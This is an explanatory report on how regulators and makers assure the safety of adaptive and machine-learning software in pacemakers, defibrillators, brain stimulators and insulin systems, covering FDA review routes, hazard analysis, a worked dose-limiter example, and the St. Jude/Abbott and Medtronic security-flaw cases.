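# Safety assurance for adaptive AI in implanted and life-critical medical devices

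## What does it mean for an implanted or life-critical device to be adaptive?

A life-critical medical device is one whose failure or wrong output can quickly cause death or serious injury. Some are implanted, such as pacemakers, which keep a heart from beating too slowly; defibrillators, which shock a heart out of a lethal rhythm; and brain stimulators, which use small electrical currents to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. Others are worn, such as insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes. All of them run software, and manufacturers sometimes have to change it while a patient depends on it, to close a security hole, fix a fault or improve the treatment. Machine learning, which fits a program's behaviour to data, adds another source of change. Manufacturers can refit a learned program whenever more data come in, and a program could in principle refit itself.

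Safety assurance means using evidence to argue that a device's risk is acceptable for a stated use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a maker's evidence and argument are sufficient. The word "adaptive" makes safety assurance confusing because engineers, doctors and regulators apply it to at least four different things, some of which are decades old and fairly easy to assure.

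### What the device contains, and which parts can change

The implanted part of a pacemaker or defibrillator is the pulse generator, a metal can that the maker welds shut to keep fluid out. According to the textbook *Cardiac Pacing for the Clinician*, the can holds a battery and circuits for sensing the heart, producing the output pulse, exchanging data with the outside and running the program. Insulated wires called leads connect the can to the heart, carrying the heart's signal in and the pulse out. ECRI's *Cardiac Rhythm Management Devices* gives their length as 45 to 70 cm. In engineering terms, the lead and its circuits are both sensor and actuator, and the microprocessor is the controller. The program it runs is firmware, which is software stored in the device's hardware that controls its basic functions.

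Software also runs outside the body. Clinic staff use a computer called a programmer to read the implant and change its settings. Many patients also have a home monitor. In the trial reported in *Cost–utility analysis of telemonitoring versus conventional hospital-based follow-up of patients with pacemakers*, a wireless unit collected data from the pacemaker every night and sent them, encrypted, over the mobile network to the maker's service centre. Computers there sorted the data by rules the doctor had chosen and sent a warning if, for example, the battery was running down early or a lead had broken. Biotronik's *CIED Hardware Overview* (2024), a set of training slides from the maker of that system, lists separate software for the generator, the programmer and remote monitoring.

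An automated insulin system has the same parts in a different arrangement. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* describes the Omnipod 5, in which a glucose sensor on the body sends a reading every five minutes to a small pump stuck to the skin. The pump runs the control algorithm and gives a tiny dose, also every five minutes, based on current and projected glucose. The patient replaces the pump at least every three days. Tandem's Control-IQ algorithm runs in a pump that the patient keeps, replacing only the insulin reservoir and tubing, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*. The CamAPS FX algorithm runs in an Android phone app. Like a defibrillator, these are all closed-loop devices, meaning that they measure the patient's state and adjust treatment without waiting for a person.

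Where the controller sits largely determines how hard it is to change.

| Part | Pacemaker or defibrillator | Automated insulin system | How it changes once the patient has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and actuator | Leads and circuits in the can | Glucose sensor, pump and tubing | Heart device: surgery. Insulin system: the patient swaps the parts |
| Controller | Firmware in the can | Algorithm in a disposable pump, a lasting pump or a phone | Firmware update, if the maker built in a way to do it; app update; new pump |
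| Settings | Pacing rate, shock thresholds | Glucose target, background insulin rate | A clinician or the user alters them in minutes |
| Outside equipment | Programmer, home monitor, cloud service | Phone app, cloud service | The maker updates it without touching the implant |

An implant's settings can now be changed without a visit to a specialist. *Realtime Remote Programming in Patients Carrying Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes connecting an ordinary programmer to a 5G terminal so that someone elsewhere could operate it from a tablet. Changes outside the body also matter to safety. *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* notes that clinics can set a defibrillator's alerts through the maker's website. The alerts a doctor receives can therefore change without any change to the implant.

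### Four things people call adaptive

The oldest kind of adaptation is a fixed rule that responds to a signal. A basic pacemaker rule is, roughly, to deliver a pulse if no natural beat arrives within one second. The rule stays the same for years, even though the treatment varies from beat to beat. Control-IQ has a rule of this kind for low glucose. If the algorithm predicts that the patient's level will fall below 70 mg/dL in the next half hour, the pump can stop the background insulin altogether. Such devices do not learn, though people often call them smart or adaptive.

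Some settings adjust to the individual patient, within limits the maker has chosen. CamAPS FX starts from the patient's body weight and total daily insulin. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* describes an algorithm that then keeps recalculating how sensitive that person is to insulin and how long a dose stays active. The same glucose reading can therefore lead to a different dose in March than it did in January. The trial used software version 0.3.71 throughout, so the method for using these estimates stayed the same as the estimates changed.

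In a third sense, a device is adaptive if its maker retrains the model and releases it as an update. For example, a defibrillator company might collect rhythm recordings from thousands of patients, retrain the model that tells dangerous rhythms from harmless ones, test it and release it as version 2. Every patient with version 2 has the same model, which doesn't change until version 3. Between releases the model is "locked", which the FDA's educational glossary defines as giving the same output each time it receives the same input and not changing with use.

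Finally, a model may change itself in use. A brain stimulator might, for example, retrain its own tremor detector every night on the day's recordings and run the new version the next morning, without an engineer checking it first. The FDA calls this continuous learning. The definition, from its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025), separates changes that software makes automatically from changes that involve human input, review or decision. The example is hypothetical because the AI devices on the market when the 2024 guidance came out were locked, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news outlet.

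The FDA's glossary also defines "continual machine learning", with "adaptive model" as a synonym. This term is easy to confuse with "continuous learning" but is broader. It covers any model with a defined process for learning from new data, and the glossary adds that makers typically validate such changes as they put them in place. The hypothetical defibrillator company's yearly retraining would arguably qualify, although it is not continuous learning in the sense of the guidance. From here on, "continuous learning" means only that software changes the model automatically after the device is in use.

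The insulin controller that tunes itself to a patient is hard to classify. Its response to a given glucose reading changes with use, so it fails the glossary's test for a locked model if the glucose reading is the only input. If the patient's estimated insulin sensitivity counts as another input, the algorithm is locked. The label probably matters less than how much of the controller can change. If a controller adjusts two numbers, and each can take 100 values, there are 10,000 combinations, and a maker can test them all in a simulator before sale. A small neural network may have tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, which is too many for anyone to test every state it might reach.

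### Why a changing device strains the evidence

Suppose a maker tests a rhythm detector and finds that it misses one dangerous episode in 500. If the maker then retrains the detector, that result describes the old version rather than the one now treating the patient. Nobody knows the new version's miss rate until someone repeats the test, and even if the new version is better on average, it may be worse for some group of patients.

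The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes a scheme in which the FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. Under this scheme, the maker submits another application when it needs to alter the device. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* acknowledges that the agency's traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies."

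Device makers may not always be able to assemble a new dataset to test each version, especially when the changes are small or come quickly, according to a research project that the FDA describes. The researchers propose reusing one central benchmark. But if a maker tries enough candidate versions against the same data, some will pass by luck, so the method for approving updates has to allow for that.

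The strain on safety assurance differs considerably between the four kinds of device. One body of evidence can support a fixed rule for as long as the rule and its use stay the same. If settings adjust within limits, the evidence has to cover the whole permitted range, including the extremes. Each retrained version needs a new safety argument, but a person can review the results and hold the update back before release. Continuous learning removes that opportunity, because the version that will treat the patient next year does not exist when the regulator reviews the device. If each implant also learns from its own wearer, a thousand patients may end up with a thousand different models. A regulator could then assess only the learning procedure and the limits around it. Whether that can be enough for a device that delivers shocks or insulin is still an open question.

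A locked model's performance can still change. The FDA's glossary describes data drift, in which the inputs a model receives come to differ from those it was developed on because the patients, the pattern of disease or the way of collecting data has changed. The resulting change in performance is called performance drift. A locked model also keeps any faults it shipped with. There are therefore safety reasons for changing devices, and the argument is about how to do it.

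### Risk classes, recall classes and reports of harm

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines how much evidence a maker must provide before sale. Most Class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices, which include pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and deep brain stimulators, generally need premarket approval (PMA), the FDA's most demanding route.

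Not all life-critical devices are in Class III. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ in 2019, it put that type of insulin controller in Class II, with special requirements, although a large overdose of insulin can kill.

Recalls also have classes, but they are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, with Class I the most serious. In a Class I recall, there is a reasonable probability that using the product will cause serious harm or death. In a Class II recall, the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In a Class III recall, harm is unlikely. The worst combination is therefore a Class III device under a Class I recall. The word "recall" misleads people because it covers any correction or removal of a marketed device. For an implant, it may mean a software update at the clinic, with the device left in place.

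The FDA often learns of device problems through adverse event reports. For all three device classes, US rules require a manufacturer to report, usually within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. A report is only a suspicion, and reports alone can't give a rate of harm because they don't include the number of devices in use.

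### What is on the FDA's list of AI devices

The Congressional Research Service put the number of AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA at about 1,450 in June 2026. By September the FDA's list had reached 1,614, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,230 were in radiology, 154 in cardiovascular medicine and 76 in neurology. The FDA cleared 1,553 through the 510(k) route and authorised 40 through De Novo, the route for novel devices of low or moderate risk. Only 21 had premarket approval.

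In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) analysed the 1,430 entries with decisions up to the end of 2025 and found almost the same mix, with 1,094 in radiology and 17 with premarket approval. They note that each row is an authorisation, so an updated version of an old product can appear as a second entry. The FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching published summaries for AI-related terms, or by classification code, so an implant whose maker describes its algorithm in other words could easily be missing. MedTech Dive, which tracks the list, adds that it is not exhaustive and that the FDA sometimes adds older devices, which helps explain why counts from different months do not quite agree.

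The list does not show which devices are implants. Premarket approval is a rough proxy that errs both ways, because some high-risk devices stay outside the body and some insulin controllers have 510(k) clearance instead. Still, it is safe to conclude that findings about "FDA-authorised AI devices" are mostly about software that processes medical images. Much of that software flags possible abnormalities for a radiologist, who can disagree before anything happens to the patient, whereas no one can intervene in the seconds before a defibrillator delivers a shock.

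The list would also provide little clinical evidence to draw on. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device cleared up to early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Such a search will miss trials that weren't registered under the device's name, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher.

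## How do regulators review the software of a life-critical device before sale?

The FDA reviews a pacemaker's firmware as part of the pacemaker and has no separate route to market for software. The route for that type of device determines what the maker has to prove.

### What the maker has to prove on each route

To get premarket approval, the maker has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Roughly, this means sound scientific evidence that the probable benefits to patients outweigh the probable risks. The application contains the design, laboratory and animal tests, clinical results, manufacturing methods and proposed instructions for use. The FDA may ask a panel of outside experts for advice, and it usually inspects the factory.

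To be substantially equivalent for 510(k) clearance, a new device must have the same intended use as the one already on sale. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one. An AI device can pass this test against a device without AI, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). A company could therefore compare a learned insulin controller with an older rule-based one, but it would have to persuade reviewers that learned dosing doesn't raise different safety questions.

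The De Novo route, which Control-IQ took in 2019, does not require comparison with a device already on the market. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets requirements called "special controls" for the new type of device. Makers of later devices of that type can use 510(k) clearance if their devices meet these requirements. For insulin controllers, the requirements include clinical data, tests with typical users, and a secure and reliable connection to the pump and sensor.

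The usual evidence differs between implants and insulin controllers, partly because their results appear at different speeds. Glucose responds to insulin within hours, so a trial lasting a few months can measure how well a controller works. Tandem supported Control-IQ with a six-month randomised trial of 168 people. A defibrillator may be implanted for years before the first dangerous rhythm occurs, so makers of implants rely heavily on laboratory tests and recorded heart signals, alongside at least one "pivotal" trial, the main clinical study behind an approval.

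For every route to market, the FDA recommends a fuller set of software documents if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The set includes the requirements, the detailed design, tests of individual pieces of code, the version history and a list of known, unfixed bugs. Reviewers generally read these documents rather than the source code, so they rely on the documents to reflect the quality of the maker's engineering accurately. In a 510(k) review, the FDA generally does not check whether the company complies with quality system rules, which govern how it designs and manufactures its products.

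### How a maker changes a device already on sale

Once a device has premarket approval, its maker generally needs the FDA's agreement before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* explains that the type of submission depends mainly on the data needed to show that the changed device is still safe and effective.

| Submission | Typical use | When the maker can make the change |
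|---|---|---|
| New PMA | A new generation of device, or a different patient population | After approval of a complete new application |
| Panel-track supplement | A significant design change or new use that needs substantial clinical data | After a full review, sometimes with an outside panel |
| 180-day supplement | A significant change to components, materials or software, usually with new laboratory tests only | After an in-depth review and approval |
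| Real-time supplement | A minor change to design, software or labelling | After the FDA and the maker review it together, at a meeting or similar |
| Special supplement | A labelling or manufacturing change that improves safety | Once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies, before approval |
| 30-day notice | A change in manufacturing method | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA objects |
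| Annual report | A change with no effect on safety or effectiveness, or one the FDA has agreed to handle this way | At once, with a report later |
| Note in the maker's own files | A trivial change, such as a clearer factory procedure | At once |

A maker can't use either of the two fastest supplement routes for software. The 30-day notice covers only manufacturing changes, and the FDA's conditions of approval exclude software from the special supplement. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a defibrillator's firmware can therefore add a warning to the instructions almost at once, but it has to wait for approval before releasing the corrected code. This delays the correction but gives someone outside the company a chance to catch a bad fix.

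A retrained rhythm detector would probably need a 180-day supplement, or a panel-track supplement if the FDA wanted substantial new data from patients. It would need neither if the FDA had already authorised the change under a predetermined change control plan.

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance must apply again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. The maker itself decides whether a change meets these criteria. If it decides that no application is necessary, it records its reasons and releases the change. The FDA might not see those reasons unless it inspects the company.

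The FDA's 2017 guidance lists questions for deciding whether a software change needs a new application. A maker can usually document a change without applying again if it only strengthens security or only restores the device to its cleared specification. The maker should apply again if the change creates a new risk of significant harm that existing safeguards do not control, alters a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect the device's clinical performance, even by improving it. Dosing models are usually retrained to change how they dose, so most retraining would probably meet the last condition.

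### How often new versions have new clinical evidence

*FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) uses the FDA's database to count every approval of a pacemaker, defibrillator or cardiac resynchronisation device (which coordinates the heart's two main chambers) from 1979 to 2012. There were 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements. The median original application had 50 supplements and remained active through them for 15 years. Many supplements covered manufacturing changes, but 37% changed the device's design, or about 28 design changes for each original application.

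Rome and colleagues looked at the 180-day supplements approved from 2010 to 2012, a category that often involves significant design changes. Of these 64 supplements, 15 (23%) included new clinical data. They concluded that the FDA judges most new models safe and effective without requiring new clinical data, which makes surveillance after approval more important.

The FDA expects new laboratory tests for a 180-day supplement, so the 77% figure does not mean those new versions went untested. The agency reasons that the original clinical data should generally still apply to the changed device. That seems right for a new battery, because engineers can measure its behavior on a bench. A new rhythm detector is also fairly easy to test, because the maker can run it on thousands of recorded episodes and count the mistakes.

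An insulin controller is harder to test with old clinical data. If version 2 would have given a larger dose at noon, the glucose readings recorded that afternoon under version 1 don't show what would have happened under version 2. The maker needs a trial or a convincing simulation of the patient. Reusing old clinical data is therefore hardest to justify for software that acts on the patient and then responds to the result.

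Reusing old data also assumes that the original trials were good. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covers 156 novel high-risk cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2020, 123 of them implantable. Of the 165 pivotal trials it analysed, 59 (36%) were randomised. Control-IQ, a Class II device, therefore had a stronger trial design than many Class III implants. The comparison is a little unfair, since it is much easier to randomise people to a pump program than to surgery.

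*Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* covers 52 therapeutic devices that received original approval from 2019 to 2023 on the basis of comparisons with past patients or a fixed performance target, rather than with patients treated at the same time. Of these, 39 were implantable and 33 treated cardiovascular conditions. Such comparisons are weaker evidence because other care improves over the years, which can make a new device look better than it is. However, half of the 52 belonged to types that the FDA had first approved more than five years earlier, so there was at least some past experience to compare with.

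Neither later study repeats the count of supplements, so the 23% figure is more than a decade old. Together, the three studies show that a new version of an implant may rely on a trial of an earlier model, and that this trial may have had no comparison group treated at the same time.

### The engineering file

Clinical trials are too small to reveal every rare fault, so much of the safety argument comes from engineering. ISO 14971, the main standard for hazard analysis, distinguishes a hazard (a potential source of harm, such as insulin) from a hazardous situation (a sleeping patient receiving too much of it) and from the harm (a seizure or death). It defines risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity.

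The maker analyzes risk by working through chains of events. Suppose a failing glucose sensor reads 250 mg/dL when the true level is 110. The controller gives a large dose of insulin, the patient sleeps through the alarm, and glucose falls dangerously low. The maker estimates the risk and tries to reduce it, first by changing the design, then by adding protection such as a dose limit, and only as a last resort by warning the user. It also has to check whether each safeguard creates new risks. A strict dose limit, for example, could leave someone with too little insulin during an illness. The FDA expects makers to consider normal operation, faults and user error.

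The probability that ordinary software will fail is hard to estimate because a bug doesn't wear out like a battery, but is there from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise. Engineers therefore often assume that the software will fail and estimate how likely the failure is to cause harm. A maker can measure a learned model's error rate, but has to measure it again after each retraining. The FDA recommends that makers of AI devices also use AAMI CR34971, which adapts ISO 14971 to machine learning.

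IEC 62304 covers how a company writes and maintains medical software. It classifies software by the worst harm a failure could contribute to, from Class A (no injury) to Class C (death or serious injury). For Class C, the maker documents the requirements, architecture and detailed design, tests the separate units and then the whole, and records which test covers each requirement and safeguard. After release, the maker must control versions, investigate problems and analyse how each change affects the safeguards. These are good practices, but following them doesn't show that an algorithm's doses are medically right. They also fit learned models imperfectly, because no one can identify which weights in a neural network satisfy a requirement.

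Quality-system rules also require makers to have procedures for checking, reviewing and approving design changes before putting them into effect. According to the FDA draft, this includes changes to devices automated with software. The agency replaced most of its own quality rules with the international standard ISO 13485 in February 2026, but describes the requirements as substantially similar overall. A device that rewrites its own model overnight seems to break the rule that changes must be approved first. The maker's best reply would probably be that the design is the learning procedure and its limits, which people did approve, and that each night's model is only an output of that design.

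A hazard analysis and test reports may not explain to a reviewer why the evidence shows that a device is safe. In 2014 the FDA recommended that makers of infusion pumps, which include insulin pumps, submit a safety assurance case. The agency had received about 56,000 adverse event reports about infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009 and found that software defects were among the common problems. An assurance case has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for each, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. This structure lets a reviewer challenge a particular step, but the maker starts from the conclusion it wants and may not look very hard for evidence against it.

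### An example: limiting an insulin dose

In a hypothetical insulin pump, a learned model proposes a dose every five minutes, and a separate limiter, written in ordinary code, either passes the dose on or cuts it. The limiter allows extra insulin, beyond the normal background rate, only when the glucose sensor reads at least 180 mg/dL. It also keeps its own count of how much extra insulin is still active in the body and never lets that exceed 2 units.

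The maker claims that an error in the model can't by itself push an adult user's glucose below 54 mg/dL, a level that doctors treat as serious. Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a typical user's glucose by 40 mg/dL, so 2 units would bring it from 180 down to 100. If the sensor reads 20 too high and each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50 instead, the true level falls from 160 to 60, which is unpleasantly low but still above 54. This holds only if the background insulin rate would otherwise keep glucose steady, so the maker needs a separate analysis for exercise.

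Now the maker retrains the model on another year of data and leaves the limiter alone.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are low enough | Patients' measured responses to insulin, and sensor accuracy tests | Still valid for the same patients and sensor |
| The limiter enforces them whatever the model proposes | Code review, and tests with extreme or nonsensical doses | Still valid if the limiter's code is the same |
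| The model can't delay or bypass the limiter | Tests of the complete software under heavy load and with deliberate faults | Needs repeating, as a larger model may use more time or memory |
| The model rarely brings glucose close to 60 | Trial and simulator results for the old model | Lapses |

The last row matters even though the model never breaks a limit. The old model might have brought a typical user down to 60 once a year, and the new one might do it every week. The worst case would be the same, but the probability in the hazard analysis would be wrong. The limiter also doesn't ensure that patients get enough insulin. All the evidence that they do comes from trials and simulations of the old model, so it no longer applies either.

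The limiter must be independent of the learned model. If it took its estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity from that model, retraining could change the limit, and the evidence in the first row would lapse too. If the model retrained every night, the evidence about its typical behaviour would lapse every night, but the evidence for a fixed, separate limiter could remain valid for years. This is a good reason to base as much of the safety argument as possible on parts that do not learn.

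### What the January 2025 draft would add

The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices covers applications by all three routes. The agency published it on January 7, 2025 and invited comments by April 7, according to the FDA notice. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources allowed. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. It was still a draft in early December 2026. Even the final version will contain recommendations rather than binding rules.

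Much of the draft concerns data. The FDA wants makers to explain where their training and test data came from, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept the test data away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, and the agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Makers should also report results for subgroups, such as older patients, and describe the model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one.

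Other recommendations apply directly to devices that change. The maker should explain any differences between the tested and released versions and assess whether they affect safety. Study protocols should include a way to record which version or state of the device each patient used. For an insulin controller that tunes itself, this could mean saving its internal estimates along with the software version. Devices that monitor a patient over time and need periodic recalibration may require studies of whether their readings stay stable and follow real changes.

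The draft also covers plans for monitoring performance after sale. The FDA acknowledges that testing before sale may not fully control the risk of performance drift, and that people may be less likely to notice a decline when a device is highly automated, as most closed-loop implants are. Even so, the agency would not generally require a monitoring plan for 510(k) clearance. It could make one a special control for a new De Novo device type or a condition of premarket approval. A learned insulin controller could reach the market without such a plan, unless the special controls for its type required one.

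Many of the draft's examples come from medical imaging, where a clinician reads the model's output. Makers of closed-loop devices have to combine the draft with separate FDA guidance on technology that automatically controls a patient's physiology. The FDA's newest document on AI devices, a discussion paper published in August (FDA, 2026), is even less relevant to implants. It covers generative AI, and as of June the Congressional Research Service knew of no authorised device that used generative AI.

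The FDA says very little about continuous learning in the draft. It encourages companies considering models that update automatically or continuously to talk to the agency early in development and to read its guidance on predetermined change control plans. It does not say what evidence would be enough to approve such a model.

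## What happened when implanted devices were found to have security flaws?

Review before sale does not find every fault. Between 2016 and 2021, two large makers of heart implants, St. Jude Medical and Medtronic, had to correct security flaws in devices already implanted in patients. A security flaw is a weakness that could let an outsider read a device's data or change how it works. These cases show how long it takes to change an implant's software when the maker, the regulator and the public all know about a flaw.

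### St. Jude Medical and Abbott, 2014 to 2018

St. Jude received a warning about the security of its defibrillators more than two years before the public did, in an outside firm's report dated April 2, 2014. The company had paid the firm to assess the defibrillators and the equipment around them. The FDA later compared the report with St. Jude's own files in a warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017). The firm had concluded that St. Jude was not adequately controlling several risks, but the company's updated risk files rated those risks acceptable. The firm had also identified a hazard in a feature for emergency access to the defibrillators. St. Jude listed the feature only as a safeguard, a mistake that hazard analysis is meant to catch, and so never properly estimated the risk.

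In 2016 the security research company MedSec found flaws in St. Jude's devices. It passed its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, according to HIPAA Journal, a trade news outlet. Muddy Waters was a short-seller, meaning that it sold borrowed shares and hoped to buy them back for less. It published the allegations in a report dated August 25, 2016, and disclosed that it was betting against St. Jude's shares. Fortune (2017) reported that St. Jude was then preparing to sell itself to Abbott for $25 billion, and that Muddy Waters said the flaws could cause the deal to collapse. The FDA learned of the flaws only after the report came out, according to its *Cybersecurity* page, a running list of security notices.

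St. Jude said it had investigated the allegations, and it sued Muddy Waters for defamation, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The FDA and the Department of Homeland Security started their own investigation. Meanwhile, St. Jude's engineers were working on a fix. The FDA letter dates a pilot release of new home monitor software to December 7, 2016, 104 days after the report. Suing over the report while acting on it was not necessarily hypocritical, since a report can be right that a flaw exists but wrong about how dangerous it is.

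Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude in the first days of January 2017. On January 9, St. Jude released the new software for all its home monitors, called Merlin@home. The FDA and a Homeland Security team both issued their first safety notices about the flaws that day. The team's notices now appear on the website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) describes a flaw that could let a highly skilled attacker interfere with communications between the monitor and the company's servers. The FDA warned that an unauthorised user could then change commands to the implant and drain its battery, according to the American Hospital Association (2017).

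The monitors installed the update automatically over several months, as long as patients kept them connected. The FDA had judged that the monitor's health benefits outweighed the security risk, so it advised patients to leave it plugged in. But the update changed only the monitor, and the pacemakers and defibrillators had flaws of their own. CISA said St. Jude was still working with the government on further problems.

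FDA investigators inspected St. Jude's factory in Sylmar, California, from February 7 to 17, 2017, and the agency sent Abbott the warning letter on April 12. The FDA objected that St. Jude had released the January software fix before approving a formal request for corrective action, which it did only on February 7. The FDA also found that the company had not confirmed a full investigation of the root cause or completed tests showing that the fix worked and did not harm the finished device. According to CISA, an outside security firm had verified that the new version dealt with the flaw, but the quality rules require more than that. The FDA also found that when St. Jude originally tested the monitor, it checked that the monitor accepted authorised connections but did not fully check that it rejected unauthorised ones.

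An Abbott spokesman said in Fox Business' *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators* that all the problems in the letter dated from before the purchase. Abbott had already replied to the inspectors on March 13 with a list of corrections. The FDA called parts of that reply inadequate and said it could not yet judge the rest because Abbott had not supplied evidence that it had made the changes.

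The FDA then approved new firmware for the pacemakers on August 23, 2017, and Abbott released it on August 29. The update covered about 465,000 pacemakers (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). The flaws could have let an attacker near the patient change the pacemaker's settings or otherwise interfere with it (CISA, 2017, *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities*). The FDA knew of no patients harmed in this way.

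The FDA called the pacemaker update a recall. Abbott (2017) called it a "planned update" that it was treating as a "field action" after consulting the FDA. Both descriptions were accurate, because a recall can be a software correction. Abbott advised against replacing the implants, but patients had to visit a clinic for the update. The FDA advised them to discuss the risks and benefits with their doctors first, since updating a working pacemaker carries its own risk.

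The FDA approved a firmware update for the defibrillators the following spring, on April 11, 2018, and announced it on April 17. About 350,000 devices in the United States were affected, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Abbott issues firmware update for 350,000 defibrillators with cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. In a notice reprinted in Healthcare Innovation's *FDA Safety Communication* (2018), the FDA said an intruder could have drained the battery or caused wrong pacing or shocks. This time the agency recommended the update for every eligible patient. It may have been firmer because the same firmware included an alert for an unrelated battery defect. The alert makes the device vibrate if the battery starts to run down too fast.

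Two older families of defibrillator, Current and Promote, could not accept the new firmware. Abbott told doctors in its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2018) that they could permanently switch off the radio in these devices. It advised against this for most patients because they would lose wireless home monitoring. Abbott cited research linking such monitoring to better survival, but noted that the research relied on past records and had limitations. Abbott had by then settled its case with Muddy Waters, according to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*.

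### Medtronic's programmers, defibrillators and insulin pumps, 2018 to 2022

Medtronic's first case involved its CareLink programmers, clinic equipment that could download new software from Medtronic over the internet. Two outside researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, found that someone might be able to load non-Medtronic software onto them. Medtronic published a security bulletin on February 27, 2018 and an update in June. After further review with the FDA and the researchers, it concluded that some of the flaws could be exploited remotely and could harm patients, according to its *Security bulletins* (2018).

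Medtronic responded by closing the network its programmers used to download updates. The FDA approved the company's request on October 5, 2018, and Medtronic cut the programmers off on October 11. Until it reopened the network on January 30, 2020, its representatives had to visit clinics and install each update from a USB drive. Davis reports in *Medical device vendor disables internet updates over hacking risk, FDA alerts* that the flaw affected 34,000 devices. Clinics could still treat patients as before because programmers can adjust implants without the internet.

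A maker that planned to retrain an implant's model every few months would depend on a channel of this kind. If it had to close the channel for nearly 16 months, it would also have to deliver any correction for performance drift by hand. The channel is therefore part of the safety case for an updatable device, and the maker needs a plan for treating patients safely while the channel is closed.

The second case involved the radio link between Medtronic's defibrillators and its programmers and home monitors. Researchers from a security company, two universities and a Belgian hospital reported that the link had no encryption and no way of checking who was sending commands. The FDA confirmed that an unauthorised person nearby might be able to tamper with a device, and made the problem public on March 21, 2019. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of units, according to RAPS, the professional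 society for regulatory staff.

Medtronic had no fix ready when the FDA published *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019). The agency told doctors and patients to keep using the devices, keep the home monitors plugged in and get equipment only from the clinic or the manufacturer. It advised against replacing a defibrillator just because of the security flaw. Doctors could not switch off the radio link because the devices had no setting for it. The agency said the existing design gave some protection because an attacker would have to be close by while the radio was active, and outside the clinic it was active only briefly.

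Medtronic then released the fixes in stages, recording them in a bulletin that it kept updating (Medtronic, 2019). The first group of models got new software on January 30, 2020, the day the programmers' download network reopened. The two events are probably linked, because an implant receives its update from the programmer at a clinic visit. More models followed on June 4, 2020, some of them only in the United States. On April 8, 2021, Medtronic released what it called a final update, for the Protecta family. By June 3, 2021, the US-only versions were available in other countries whose regulators had approved them.

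The bulletin lists no update for nine of its 21 entries for affected implants, including the Concerto, Consulta, Secura and Virtuoso defibrillators. For patients with these implants, the interim advice of March 2019 seems to have become permanent.

On June 27, 2019, the FDA announced that someone nearby could connect to certain Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps without permission. That person could make a pump give too much insulin, causing dangerously low glucose, or stop it, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (FDA, 2019) said that Medtronic could not update these models and recommended that patients replace them. Medtronic offered alternative pumps to an estimated 4,000 US patients, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). While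 they waited, patients were to keep the pump under their control, watch their glucose closely and cancel any dose they had not asked for.

Replacing a pump was a reasonable remedy because it sits outside the body. Replacing a defibrillator takes surgery, so the FDA advised against it in the radio-link case even though it had no software fix to offer.

In September 2022 the FDA warned of a security flaw in a newer line of pumps, the MiniMed 600 series, which includes the closed-loop 670G. An intruder could have made the pump deliver too much or too little insulin, but only if they were nearby while the patient was pairing it with another component. Medtronic's correction was a set of actions and precautions for users.

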